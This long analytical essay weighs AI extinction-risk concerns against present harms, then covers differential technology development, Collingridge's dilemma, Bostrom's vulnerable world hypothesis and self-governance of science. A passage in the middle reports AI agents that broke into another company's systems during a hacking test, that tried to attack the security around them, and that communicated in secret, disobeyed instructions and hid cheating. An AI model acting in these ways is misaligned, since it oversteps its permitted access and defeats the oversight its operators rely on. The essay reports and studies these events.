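Swoboda and colleagues also looked at what governments had done. Uuk, a coauthor, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral, but anyone can check the measures it cites. A good test is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, a few months after hundreds of scientists and executives had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If their warning had displaced concern about present harms, we would expect the order to neglect those harms. But the harms that Swoboda and colleagues list from the order are bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses, which are the ones critics say are neglected. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

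The order covered both kinds of harm, but its list of subjects doesn't show how much effort officials put into each. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it is also poor evidence of what a government would have enforced.

California is a sharper comparison because its governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on both kinds of bill in 2024. He signed several on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the largest models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. He said the bill might burden the state's AI companies, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

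In their review of the academic literature on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report the critics' reply that bills like SB 1047 steer the American debate towards speculative threats. The critics had some grounds for this, since the bill referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Even a failed bill takes up hearings and lobbyists' time, but SB 1047 did not stop the legislature from passing the deepfake laws in the same year.

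Deepfakes may be the easiest of the present harms to legislate against, because almost no one defends them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) gives a longer list of harms that talk of catastrophe is said to hide, including strained power grids, water use, exploited workers, the taking of people's data, and surveillance. Its main concern is who owns the technology and who gets the gains, which laws against deepfakes don't address. Fear of extinction isn't necessarily the reason for that gap, because companies would resist laws on ownership and labour whatever the newspapers were discussing. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, by playing down risks.

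The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues agree that the summit emphasised existential risk, but think this is natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. The comparison is weak, because disinformation crosses borders as easily as a rogue AI would. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse images, terrorist content and disinformation, but added that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the warning, argues that neither the talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do in the global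 South. It points to the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before large language models existed.

In the United States, people campaigning about extinction risk and people campaigning about present harms now face the same obstacle. President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation of AI, and prefers a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). His stated priority is to beat China. Limits on state law could block a rule about biased hiring software as easily as one about catastrophic risk, so the race with China is a bigger threat to each group's goals than the other group is.

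### Shared causes and conflicting remedies

Several scholars reject the idea that concern about future harms must compete with concern about present ones. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a 2019 article, "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI", that splitting into two camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected and the rules made for today's systems will shape what is possible later. Henrik Sætra and John Danaher warned in 2023 that if the two sides keep fighting, society may fail to manage either kind of risk.

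Carina Prunkl, one of Swoboda's co-authors, and Jess Whittlestone questioned the distinction itself in 2020. They argued that people who say "near-term" or "long-term" may be talking about how advanced the AI is, when the harm arrives, how certain it is, or how extreme it would be. These features often don't go together. A terrorist who used an existing model to help make a pathogen would cause an extreme harm with current technology. Mass unemployment could be some way off and still fall far short of extinction.

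The clearest example for the argument from shared causes is a machine that pursues the wrong goal. A company that trains hiring software to pick people like its past recruits may end up with software that has learned the old managers' prejudices, because the designers gave it the wrong goal. Swoboda and colleagues describe the fear about superintelligence in similar terms, comparing it to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. However, a company can withdraw its hiring software, while a superintelligent system might prevent anyone from switching it off.

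Present systems could also make older dangers worse without becoming superintelligent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that existential-risk researchers had rarely considered this, and describes how current and near-term AI could affect threats they had already identified. For instance, if AI spread many convincing falsehoods, governments might find it harder to agree on how to respond to a pandemic. Work to protect present voters from disinformation would then also reduce the extreme risk from pandemics.

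Remedies can overlap as well, which reduces the competition between the two concerns without ending it. Suppose a law lets independent auditors examine every powerful model before release. They could check whether it treats loan applicants unfairly and whether it can break into a power company's network. The legal right of access and the power to delay a release serve both purposes. But the tests differ, and if the auditors have 100 days for each model, each day they spend testing for hacking leaves one fewer for testing loan decisions. Swoboda and colleagues concede that cleaning the training data might help with bias but do nothing about existential risk.

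Remedies for one kind of harm sometimes make the other worse, which is a more serious problem than distraction. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* warns that strict licences and costly compliance rules, which people who fear catastrophe often support, may favour established laboratories. A costly screening rule could likewise favour the largest DNA suppliers. According to TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. An existential-risk researcher might accept fewer companies in return for greater safety, because a small number would be easier to supervise, while a responsible-innovation scholar would see a loss of public control. To limit the damage, the two sides could support exempting small developers or paying their compliance costs.

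Critics of extinction narratives sometimes come close to the argument from shared causes. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, and very little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Drawing on Nordmann's objection to "if and then" reasoning, they want researchers to study how people build, own and use AI now instead of starting from the worst imaginable outcome. They add that any future AI might bring depends on these present conditions. If so, existential-risk researchers should want to study them too. Jecker and colleagues also think that talk of extinction diverts attention, but they still recommend taking extinction seriously alongside poverty, unfairness and risks unrelated to AI.

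### What has changed since 2017

In 2017, Maynard could reasonably contrast a hypothetical problem with real ones. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) still called the discussion of existential risk "speculative ideology", arguing that sixty years of AI research had produced neither self-improving machines nor machines that strategically defied their makers. It recommended assigning catastrophe a low probability until there was concrete, replicable evidence of the necessary capabilities and failures.

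Some of that evidence has now appeared. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI applies this label to a model that meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
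- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped from a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Some evidence concerns misbehaviour as well as skill. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the runs, while Astra, a later model, never did. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of apocalyptic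 predictions, doubts that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but accepts that they communicated in secret, disobeyed their instructions and covered up cheating. It concludes that software need not be conscious, or even autonomous, to do terrible damage.

Some severe risks from AI are therefore no longer speculative. Anyone would count a large attack on hospitals or power stations as a present harm, and researchers who began by studying superintelligence have spent years thinking about how to contain systems that could carry out such an attack.

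To cause extinction, a machine that can break into well-protected computers would still need a way to kill people everywhere, including those who barely depend on computers. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, summarising a debate at *MIT Technology Review*, finds credible routes from AI to deaths through cyberattacks, war and biological weapons, but calls the further step to extinction highly uncertain. One of the contributors saw no realistic route to extinction from present-day capabilities. OpenAI's announcement also rests on the company's own tests of a product it was about to sell. The company might therefore be tempted to exaggerate the model's power, although it says it also delayed parts of Astra's development, a costly step to take just for publicity.

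Stilgoe's remark about engineers has held up better than the complaint about speculation. Much of OpenAI's response to Astra consists of more AI. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it runs automated classifiers that check the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. It also used simpler methods, pausing some training and restricting access to the most dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", judged that Astra met it, and decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release.

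## Whether harm can be foreseen early enough to steer technology

Existential-risk researchers worried early about AI systems that would be hard to contain, but they also worried about self-replicating "nanobots", which nobody has built. Because their record is mixed, it matters how heavily a policy relies on such warnings.

Existential-risk researchers want to identify dangerous technologies in advance, so that governments can delay them and speed up protective ones. Responsible-innovation scholars expect less from foresight, because anticipation in their sense does not require prediction.

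### Putting protection first

In 2002, Bostrom argued that it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology that promised large profits. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a nanobot that copies itself in the wild. He therefore wanted governments to concentrate on the speed and order in which technologies are developed, an approach known as differential technology development. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

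Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reprints the passage and thinks it dismisses bans too quickly. He compares bans to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but still benefit him.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains why the order in which technologies arrive would matter even if people eventually built everything they could. Nothing in particular required vaccines to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, the peoples of the Americas could have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

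Sandberg was also one of five researchers who turned Bostrom's idea into a detailed proposal, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022). It divides technologies into four classes. The examples here are mostly Sandberg's.

| Class | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe | Making a dangerous virus more transmissible |
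| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to prevent or reduce its harm | Coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the technology | A vaccine against a whole family of viruses |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

The line between safety and defensive technologies is not sharp. Sandberg counts carbon capture at a power station as a safety technology but seat belts in a car as defensive, though engineers add both to an existing machine. Timing also matters within a single project. The American government ordered coded locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, took years to comply and may have set the codes to all zeros. Responsible-innovation researchers have a similar idea called Safe-by-Design, which *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* describes as anticipating risks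 during design, because preventing harm is better than dealing with its consequences.

The proposal depends on people being able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year until a defence arrives and removes the danger. If the defence comes five years after the technology, the chance of getting through all five years safely is 0.99^5, or about 95.1 per cent, which leaves a 4.9 per cent chance of catastrophe. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years, the danger lasts only two years and the chance of catastrophe falls to 1 − 0.99^2, or about 2.0 per cent. Delaying the technology by three years would reduce the risk by the same amount.

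The gain shrinks if work on the defence also speeds up the danger. For example, vaccine researchers who study how a virus evades immunity may show others how to make a virus that evades it.

| Years by which the defence work brings the danger forward | Years without a defence | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 6 | 5.9% |

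The policy achieves nothing if the danger also arrives three years early, and it makes things worse if the danger arrives four years early.

A defence can also raise the yearly risk by making people bolder. If the promise of a vaccine draws so many laboratories into the work that the yearly chance rises to 2.5 per cent, two years without a defence are about as dangerous as the original five. Pruss (2010) points out that making an activity safer can increase the total risk to society if enough people take it up as a result. *Notes on risk compensation* applies similar reasoning to a laboratory developing a dangerous technology while outsiders do extra safety work. The extra work always improves the odds of survival if the laboratory's plans are fixed, but a real laboratory can change its plans in response.

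The example also assumes a perfect defence. If the defence only halves the yearly risk, the total chance of catastrophe over 50 years is 24.1 per cent when it arrives after five years and 22.9 per cent when it arrives after two. Improving the defence would then reduce the risk far more than introducing it sooner.

Delaying a technology also delays its benefits. Clancy's *when technology goes bad* describes a scenario by the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises the growth of income per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone. A three-year delay would leave people about a fifth poorer at the end of it than they would otherwise have been. Whether they should accept that loss depends partly on how quickly extra wealth stops making them better off.

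### Anticipating the effects

Sandberg acknowledges that people have failed to foresee the effects of new technologies. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials saw no significant military value in the work, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design the stealth bomber.

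He thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from what defines the technology. Physicists could tell before anyone had built a nuclear bomb that it would be vastly more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Likewise, the danger of an experiment meant to make a virus spread more easily is clear without a forecast. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, supports this part of his case, finding that societies have tended to manage risks better when they understood how the harm would come about, even if the technology was new.

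Steady trends also make some harms easier to foresee. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so fast for so long that Sandberg expects keeping a genome private to become nearly impossible. He adds that when a technology spreads slowly, people can watch its effects and respond, as they did with car safety. But that means waiting for accidents, which doesn't work when the accident could be extinction.

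Ordinary safety innovation often follows an accident. VoxEU's *Risk-mitigating technologies* reports that manufacturers filed more patents and brought out new products faster after press coverage of accidents with CT scanners, even without changes in liability or regulation. Differential technology development calls for the same effort before anyone has been hurt.

Encryption is the clearest case of people foreseeing a harm early enough to act on it. Mathematicians know that a powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the codes that now protect private data, and according to Sandberg, the American National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to replace those codes before such a computer is built. This threat is unusually easy to specify years in advance because it follows directly from what the computer would do.

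### Changing the timing

Governments can speed up a technology. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each brought their technology forward by at least a decade, but he calls them bad examples because each depended on an arms race and a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

Vaccines are a more useful precedent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, traces the ideas behind mRNA vaccines to papers from the 1960s and finds that their development was held back mainly by a lack of money and effort, rather than by gaps in understanding. When covid-19 arrived, a large government programme solved many of the design and manufacturing problems within months. This suggests that earlier funding could have brought the vaccines forward, though the urgency of the pandemic also produced volunteers, customers and political support that money might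 not have secured without one.

Sandbrink and colleagues rely most on the precedent of low-emission energy. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings reduce it to roughly 11 per cent of its starting level. Persistent investment, much of it from people who wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, kept the industry going while its product was still uncompetitive.

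This is good evidence that people can change a technology's timing, but weaker evidence that they can foresee harm. By Sandberg's own account, early supporters of solar power may have been worried mostly about fossil fuels running out, and climate change became a strong motive later. The world may therefore have gained a defence against climate change partly because people feared fuel shortages. Coal and oil were also already in use, so nobody had to identify the risky technology in advance.

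The substitutes also carry risks. *The low‐carbon risk society* lists 12 risk trade-offs for each of three low-carbon technologies: solar power, electric cars and better-insulated buildings. A substitute can reduce one particular danger and still create others, though a long list of side effects doesn't make solar panels as harmful as coal.

Slowing a technology down is hard. None of the bans Sandberg surveyed was completely effective, but he concludes that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, few people want the technology, and one authority makes and enforces the decision. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle. The American attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the same decade largely failed because people could send the code anywhere over the internet.

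Bans affect research and commerce more than they affect criminals, because scientists need grants and companies avoid lawsuits. Bans might therefore stop dangerous research while it still depends on open science, as with mirror life, microbes made of mirror-image molecules that scientists have not yet been able to create. A technology is much harder to stop once it is cheap, easy to hide and in demand, which is why Sandberg puts more faith in speeding up defences.

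### From a principle to a consideration

Between 2022 and 2024, Sandbrink and colleagues changed how they presented differential technology development. Their first preprint, *Differential technology development* (2022), was subtitled "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks". In its abstract, they observed that work on responsible innovation had largely focused on shaping individual technologies, and proposed a principle that called on governments and other actors to use some technologies to reduce the risks of other technologies. They thought the principle might be particularly promising for "potential catastrophic risks".

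By the December 2023 revision, the "principle" had become "an innovation governance consideration". The abstract presented it as one lens for generating options, which would then need broader assessment, and not as a substitute for responsible-innovation governance as a whole. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), the version published in *Science and Public Policy*, renamed the approach. Neither of the later abstracts uses the word "catastrophic".

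The core of the proposal, including the classes of technology and the two conditions, is the same in all three versions. In each abstract, the authors find that both conditions are sometimes met. But a principle tells people what they ought to do, rather than giving them one consideration to weigh among others. The later versions go further in one respect, because they mention halting risk-increasing technologies as well as delaying them.

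The later abstracts also refer to reducing a "specific" risk across a set of technologies. This is probably the most useful change, because a technology can protect against one danger and create another. Nuclear power can replace coal and so limit climate change, but the industry may also help a country acquire material for weapons. Someone who names the risk first can describe both effects without deciding whether nuclear power is good or bad overall. The broader assessment still requires deciding which risk matters more.

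### Collingridge's own answer

Even this modest version requires somebody to predict what a technology will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that responsible-innovation scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with his answer. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge assumed that people make mistakes, so he looked for decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply rather than for better predictions.

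On this view, a government should ask how long it would take to discover that a choice was wrong, and how much it would cost to correct it. If it cannot estimate the cost, it should prefer options that need little money up front. It should also keep several options going, because a society that depends on one technology can't easily give it up. Collingridge's warning signs were long construction times, very large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. People can check for these signs before they know what harm a technology might do.

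Collingridge also saw that forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Energy planners expect demand to rise and build large power stations just in case. Consumers get used to the extra supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Forecasts about dangerous technologies could have a similar effect, because a government that believes somebody will inevitably build a weapon has a reason to build it first. Genus and Stirling do not draw this comparison.

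Solar power fits Collingridge's advice very well. The panels are small, owners can remove them, and manufacturers improve each generation using what they learned from the last. Solar power is the favourite precedent for differential technology development, but its success may owe as much to these qualities as to anyone's foresight.

Reversing a choice may not undo the damage it has done. Companies replaced CFCs once governments restricted them, but the gases already in the air went on damaging the ozone layer for decades. Collingridge's approach still has some use for irreversible harms, including extinction, because people can often tell that something would be hard to undo without knowing how likely it is to go wrong. For example, some scientists have proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals. Nobody could easily recall such a vaccine, which is a reason to prefer one that stays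 in the animal that receives it. Sandberg similarly treats vaccines that do not rely on viruses for delivery as a safer substitute.

Restraint can also be hard to reverse, so a government that means to delay a technology temporarily may delay it for much longer. According to *The worsening divergence of biotechnology*, once a society sees a technology as too risky, new evidence of safety does little to change that view, as with genetically modified crops in the European Union. Sandberg notes that when the American government keeps a patent secret, others build less on the invention even after the secrecy order ends.

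Genus and Stirling acknowledge that problems such as climate change seem to demand fast, large-scale transformation, which is hard to reconcile with Collingridge's preference for small steps. They suggest that many small steps can add up to a radical change, but concede that the tension remains. A pandemic would make it worse, because a government that wants a vaccine quickly may have to pay for factories before it knows whether the vaccine works, the kind of large early commitment that Collingridge warned against.

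### Technologies with many uses

A different objection is that the four classes cannot be applied at all, because what a technology does depends on who uses it and for what. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) calls the division into good and bad uses "far too simple", since people constantly adapt and recombine technologies in ways that are hard to predict. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) raises the problem for robotics, where openly shared designs have driven rapid progress but are also available to people who want weapons.

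Nielsen gives five examples of technologies that are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Critics of the American "Star Wars" programme argued that a shield against nuclear missiles, though it sounds defensive, would make a country feel safe enough to be more likely to strike first. Some people count climate engineering as a protection against warming, but Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. A vaccine can help an attacker who protects his own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen's other two examples are brain–computer interfaces and the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Well-informed people often tell him that the answer in such cases is obvious, but they disagree about what it is.

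Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies that could reduce risk has aged in the same way. He thought superintelligence especially worth promoting because it could help protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call building superintelligence a safety measure, although Sandberg reports that researchers still debate the argument. Bostrom also listed surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

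Sandberg replies that such judgements are possible, even if unreliable. He considers it fairly obvious that solar power is beneficial on the whole and that a new, long-lasting environmental poison is harmful. He concedes that the overall effects of the internet, encryption and human enhancement are unsettled or deeply contested, and that the approach works poorly for general-purpose technologies. He thinks it works best when a protective technology acts directly on a known problem. He adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree on what would make it safer. That seems right for seat belts and vaccines but not for the missile shield, where the dispute was about safety itself.

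If a harmful project needs only one person to go ahead, each additional person who judges it adds another chance of a mistake. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas called this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg replies that the same effect is a blessing for protective projects. If ten independent funders each have only a 30 per cent chance of recognising a valuable vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 97 per cent.

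The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the project is protective. A harmful project that people mistake for a defence would also need only one funder. More funders make useful defences more likely to get money but don't help show which projects are useful. It is therefore sensible, as Nielsen advises, for independent people with different backgrounds to re-evaluate such projects regularly. Ulnicane, who studies research policy, similarly recommends continuing discussion across disciplines.

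Technologies can also increase or reduce one another's risks. Sandbrink and colleagues want to use the combinations that reduce risk, but Policy@Manchester (2014) warned that many future dangers may come from unexpected combinations of technologies, chemicals and materials. A defensive technology that is safe in its own trials could still cause harm when used alongside something invented later.

Stilgoe's objection to answering AI with more AI also applies to answering technology with more technology. *Evolution of the polycrisis* describes "technology traps", in which inventions create problems that people then try to solve with further inventions. Nielsen, who is broadly sympathetic to differential development, thinks its supporters have paid too little attention to the power it gives to technical experts. Sandbrink and colleagues, in a summary of their preprint, see merit in defining technology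 to include methods and the design of institutions. Under that definition, a better inspection system would count as a defence, which partly meets the objection but leaves open who decides whether to use inspectors or a machine.

### A record that could decide the matter

Both sides argue mostly from examples chosen in hindsight, which are a poor guide because people remember the predictions that were very wrong, like Maxim's, or right, like the physicists'. Nielsen calls for detailed historical surveys of which technologies had surprising effects. To test foresight fairly, historians would have to start with what people wrote before a technology was in use, and include the warnings that did not come true.

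Suppose a study looked at 100 technologies, ten of which later did serious harm, and an expert panel had warned about 20 of them, including eight of the harmful ones. The panel would have caught most of the dangers, but 12 of its 20 warnings would have been false. A government that banned all 20 technologies would have lost 12 harmless ones, some of them perhaps very valuable. A government that paid for defences against all 20 would have wasted only the cost of 12 defences, provided that none of the defences sped up a danger. The panel's record could therefore justify funding defences without justifying bans.

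Historians would also need evidence about interventions. They could compare protective technologies that narrowly won extra funding with similar ones that narrowly missed it, to see how many years sooner the funded ones arrived and whether the dangers they protect against also arrived sooner. They could study restrictions by comparing countries that imposed them with countries that did not. Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that look easy to reverse also needs testing. It will achieve much less than he hoped if people who invest in small, cheap technologies defend them as stubbornly as others defend nuclear power stations.

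No survey can include a technology that caused human extinction, so any conclusion about the worst risks must rest on milder cases. Predictions based on a technology's basic physics or biology are the most likely to hold for the worst risks too, because they do not depend on guessing what people will want, buy or invent next.

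## Who should restrain dangerous research

Even an accurate warning about a technology achieves nothing unless somebody can act on it. Bostrom considers giving that power to much stronger governments, and perhaps to a world authority. Lalitha Sundaram, who studies the governance of science, thinks scientists can do more to restrain research themselves through how they train, fund and supervise one another. Responsible-innovation scholars want the people who will live with the results to take part in the decision. A society could use all three approaches, but they conflict when the information itself is dangerous, because letting the public examine it would reveal it.

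### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Inventions cannot be put back in the urn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

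Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In Bostrom's scenario, a battery, some glass and a piece of metal would have been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and the explanation would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the excluded students would have guessed the reason. Sooner or later, extortionists and nihilists would have started destroying cities.

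The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
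- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers global catastrophes that humanity would survive. He distinguishes four ways they could happen.

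| Vulnerability | Who causes the disaster | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Nuclear bombs that almost anyone can make |
| Type-2a | Powerful states with strong reasons to attack | Weapons that let the side that strikes first escape retaliation |
| Type-2b | Very many people, each doing a little harm for a small gain | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than the real one |
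| Type-0 | Well-meaning people who take ordinary care | A physics experiment with an unforeseen and catastrophic result |

Milder remedies would help only in some cases. Secrecy gains time, but others can rediscover what one scientist has hidden. Making people less destructive helps less than one might expect. Suppose a weapon would devastate civilisation if enough people used it, but the number needed is unknown and could be anywhere from one to a million. If that number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of the range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), halving the willing attackers from 1,000 to 500 lowers the chance of disaster only from 50 to 45 per cent.

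Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require extremely effective policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to stop states. He illustrates such policing with the "freedom tag" that alarmed Cremer and Kemp. Software would classify what each wearer was doing, and officers would look at anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. No state could opt out, even to protect its citizens' privacy, because one unmonitored country could be enough for an attacker.

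He also doubts that governments could safely wait for a black ball to appear. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

### Bostrom's caveats

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment" on whether the arguments for universal surveillance outweigh those against, and admits that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are already well known.

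He does list some dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. If a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, which would be an existential catastrophe. He concedes that a surveillance system built in advance and left on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. Tighter control at home might also make wars between states worse, as it has in the past.

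Even a small error rate could lead the system to accuse many innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the system caught all of them but also picked out one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real plotter. Hardly anyone would accept imprisoning innocent people in that proportion before an attack, but Bostrom thinks the public probably would if attackers had already destroyed a few great cities.

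He suggests starting with partial measures where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology these include background checks for staff in some laboratories, tracking key materials, better systems for whistleblowers, and having funders consider how a finding might help a terrorist. These proposals are much easier to defend than the surveillance system, and they would be sensible precautions against an ordinary pandemic even if the hypothesis were false.

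### Governing science from within

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, thinks Bostrom's argument reflects a false choice between leaving scientists alone and controlling them through a central authority. She agrees that a free market in ideas cannot deal with extinction, since no insurer could pay out afterwards. But she uses "governance" to mean "how technologies are shaped and steered", which includes much that happens before any regulator is involved.

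Sundaram begins with education. Many science students have never heard of existential risk and think of safety as protecting themselves and their colleagues from accidents. She wants courses in each discipline to cover the wider consequences of research. But she recognises that doctoral students in the natural sciences usually depend on the head of the laboratory for money, equipment and a research topic. Asking awkward questions may damage their careers, so universities have to support students who do.

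Professional bodies could help, because they influence scientists long after graduation. Their codes of ethics mostly cover conduct inside the profession, such as plagiarism, discrimination and consent from research participants. Sundaram wants the codes to include responsibility for effects on the world, and the bodies to be open about money from the fossil-fuel and arms industries. Funding also influences universities. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment gave over £8.5 million to more than 50 of them through one outreach programme.

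Scientists can also act together. Sundaram thinks many senior researchers worry privately about existential risk but are uneasy about saying so, and that a joint pledge makes it easier to speak. She also wants the officials who run the biological weapons treaty to invite ordinary working scientists to their expert meetings, instead of the same few specialists every year.

Sundaram's best evidence comes from community biology laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies. Some existential-risk researchers fear that a lone amateur in one could create a pathogen by accident or on purpose. Sundaram interviewed members of these laboratories and found many informal rules in addition to national safety law. Laboratories interviewed applicants, made them accept a code of ethics, and often required them to work in pairs or groups. In 2020, laboratory leaders and safety experts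 published a shared biosafety handbook. Members also had a strong reason to be careful, because an accident would damage their reputation.

This shows that a group with no strong central authority can develop demanding rules. But it is little evidence that norms would restrain the people Bostrom fears most. Someone who wants to kill millions does not care about the reputation of amateur biology, and Sundaram accepts that some amateurs work alone. Norms are more useful against carelessness and ambition, which could also cause a catastrophe. They may even help with detection, because people who share a bench notice odd behaviour. Bostrom suggests discouraging amateur biology through licences, but if their cost closed the community laboratories, a determined loner could carry on at home with fewer people around to notice.

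### What Asilomar settled and left out

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves began in 1973, when biologists learned at a conference that colleagues could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some of them wrote to the American scientific academies asking for a study of the hazards. Paul Berg of Stanford, whose laboratory had done some of the early work, was then the lead author of a public letter asking scientists to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until they could meet to discuss them. Nobody had been hurt, and Berg later recalled that there was no evidence of either danger or safety. As far as anyone can tell, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

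Scientists met for three days at Asilomar in 1975. According to Sundaram, they agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, to develop safer organisms for the work, and to keep deferring some experiments, including those with DNA from dangerous pathogens. These recommendations became the basis for regulation in the United States and, broadly, the rest of the world.

About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers, a single bioethicist and a few journalists, who had to delay their reports. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner says the participants defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means" and excluded the purposes of the research and its possible abuse. Critics have also suspected that the scientists acted so visibly to avoid stricter rules from outside.

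Asilomar's success and its omissions probably both came from its narrow agenda. Molecular biologists could agree in three days on how to contain bacteria, but they would have needed far longer to agree on whether anyone should alter human genes, and they had no special authority to decide that. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can set safety rules for their own laboratories, but not that they can decide what a technology is for.

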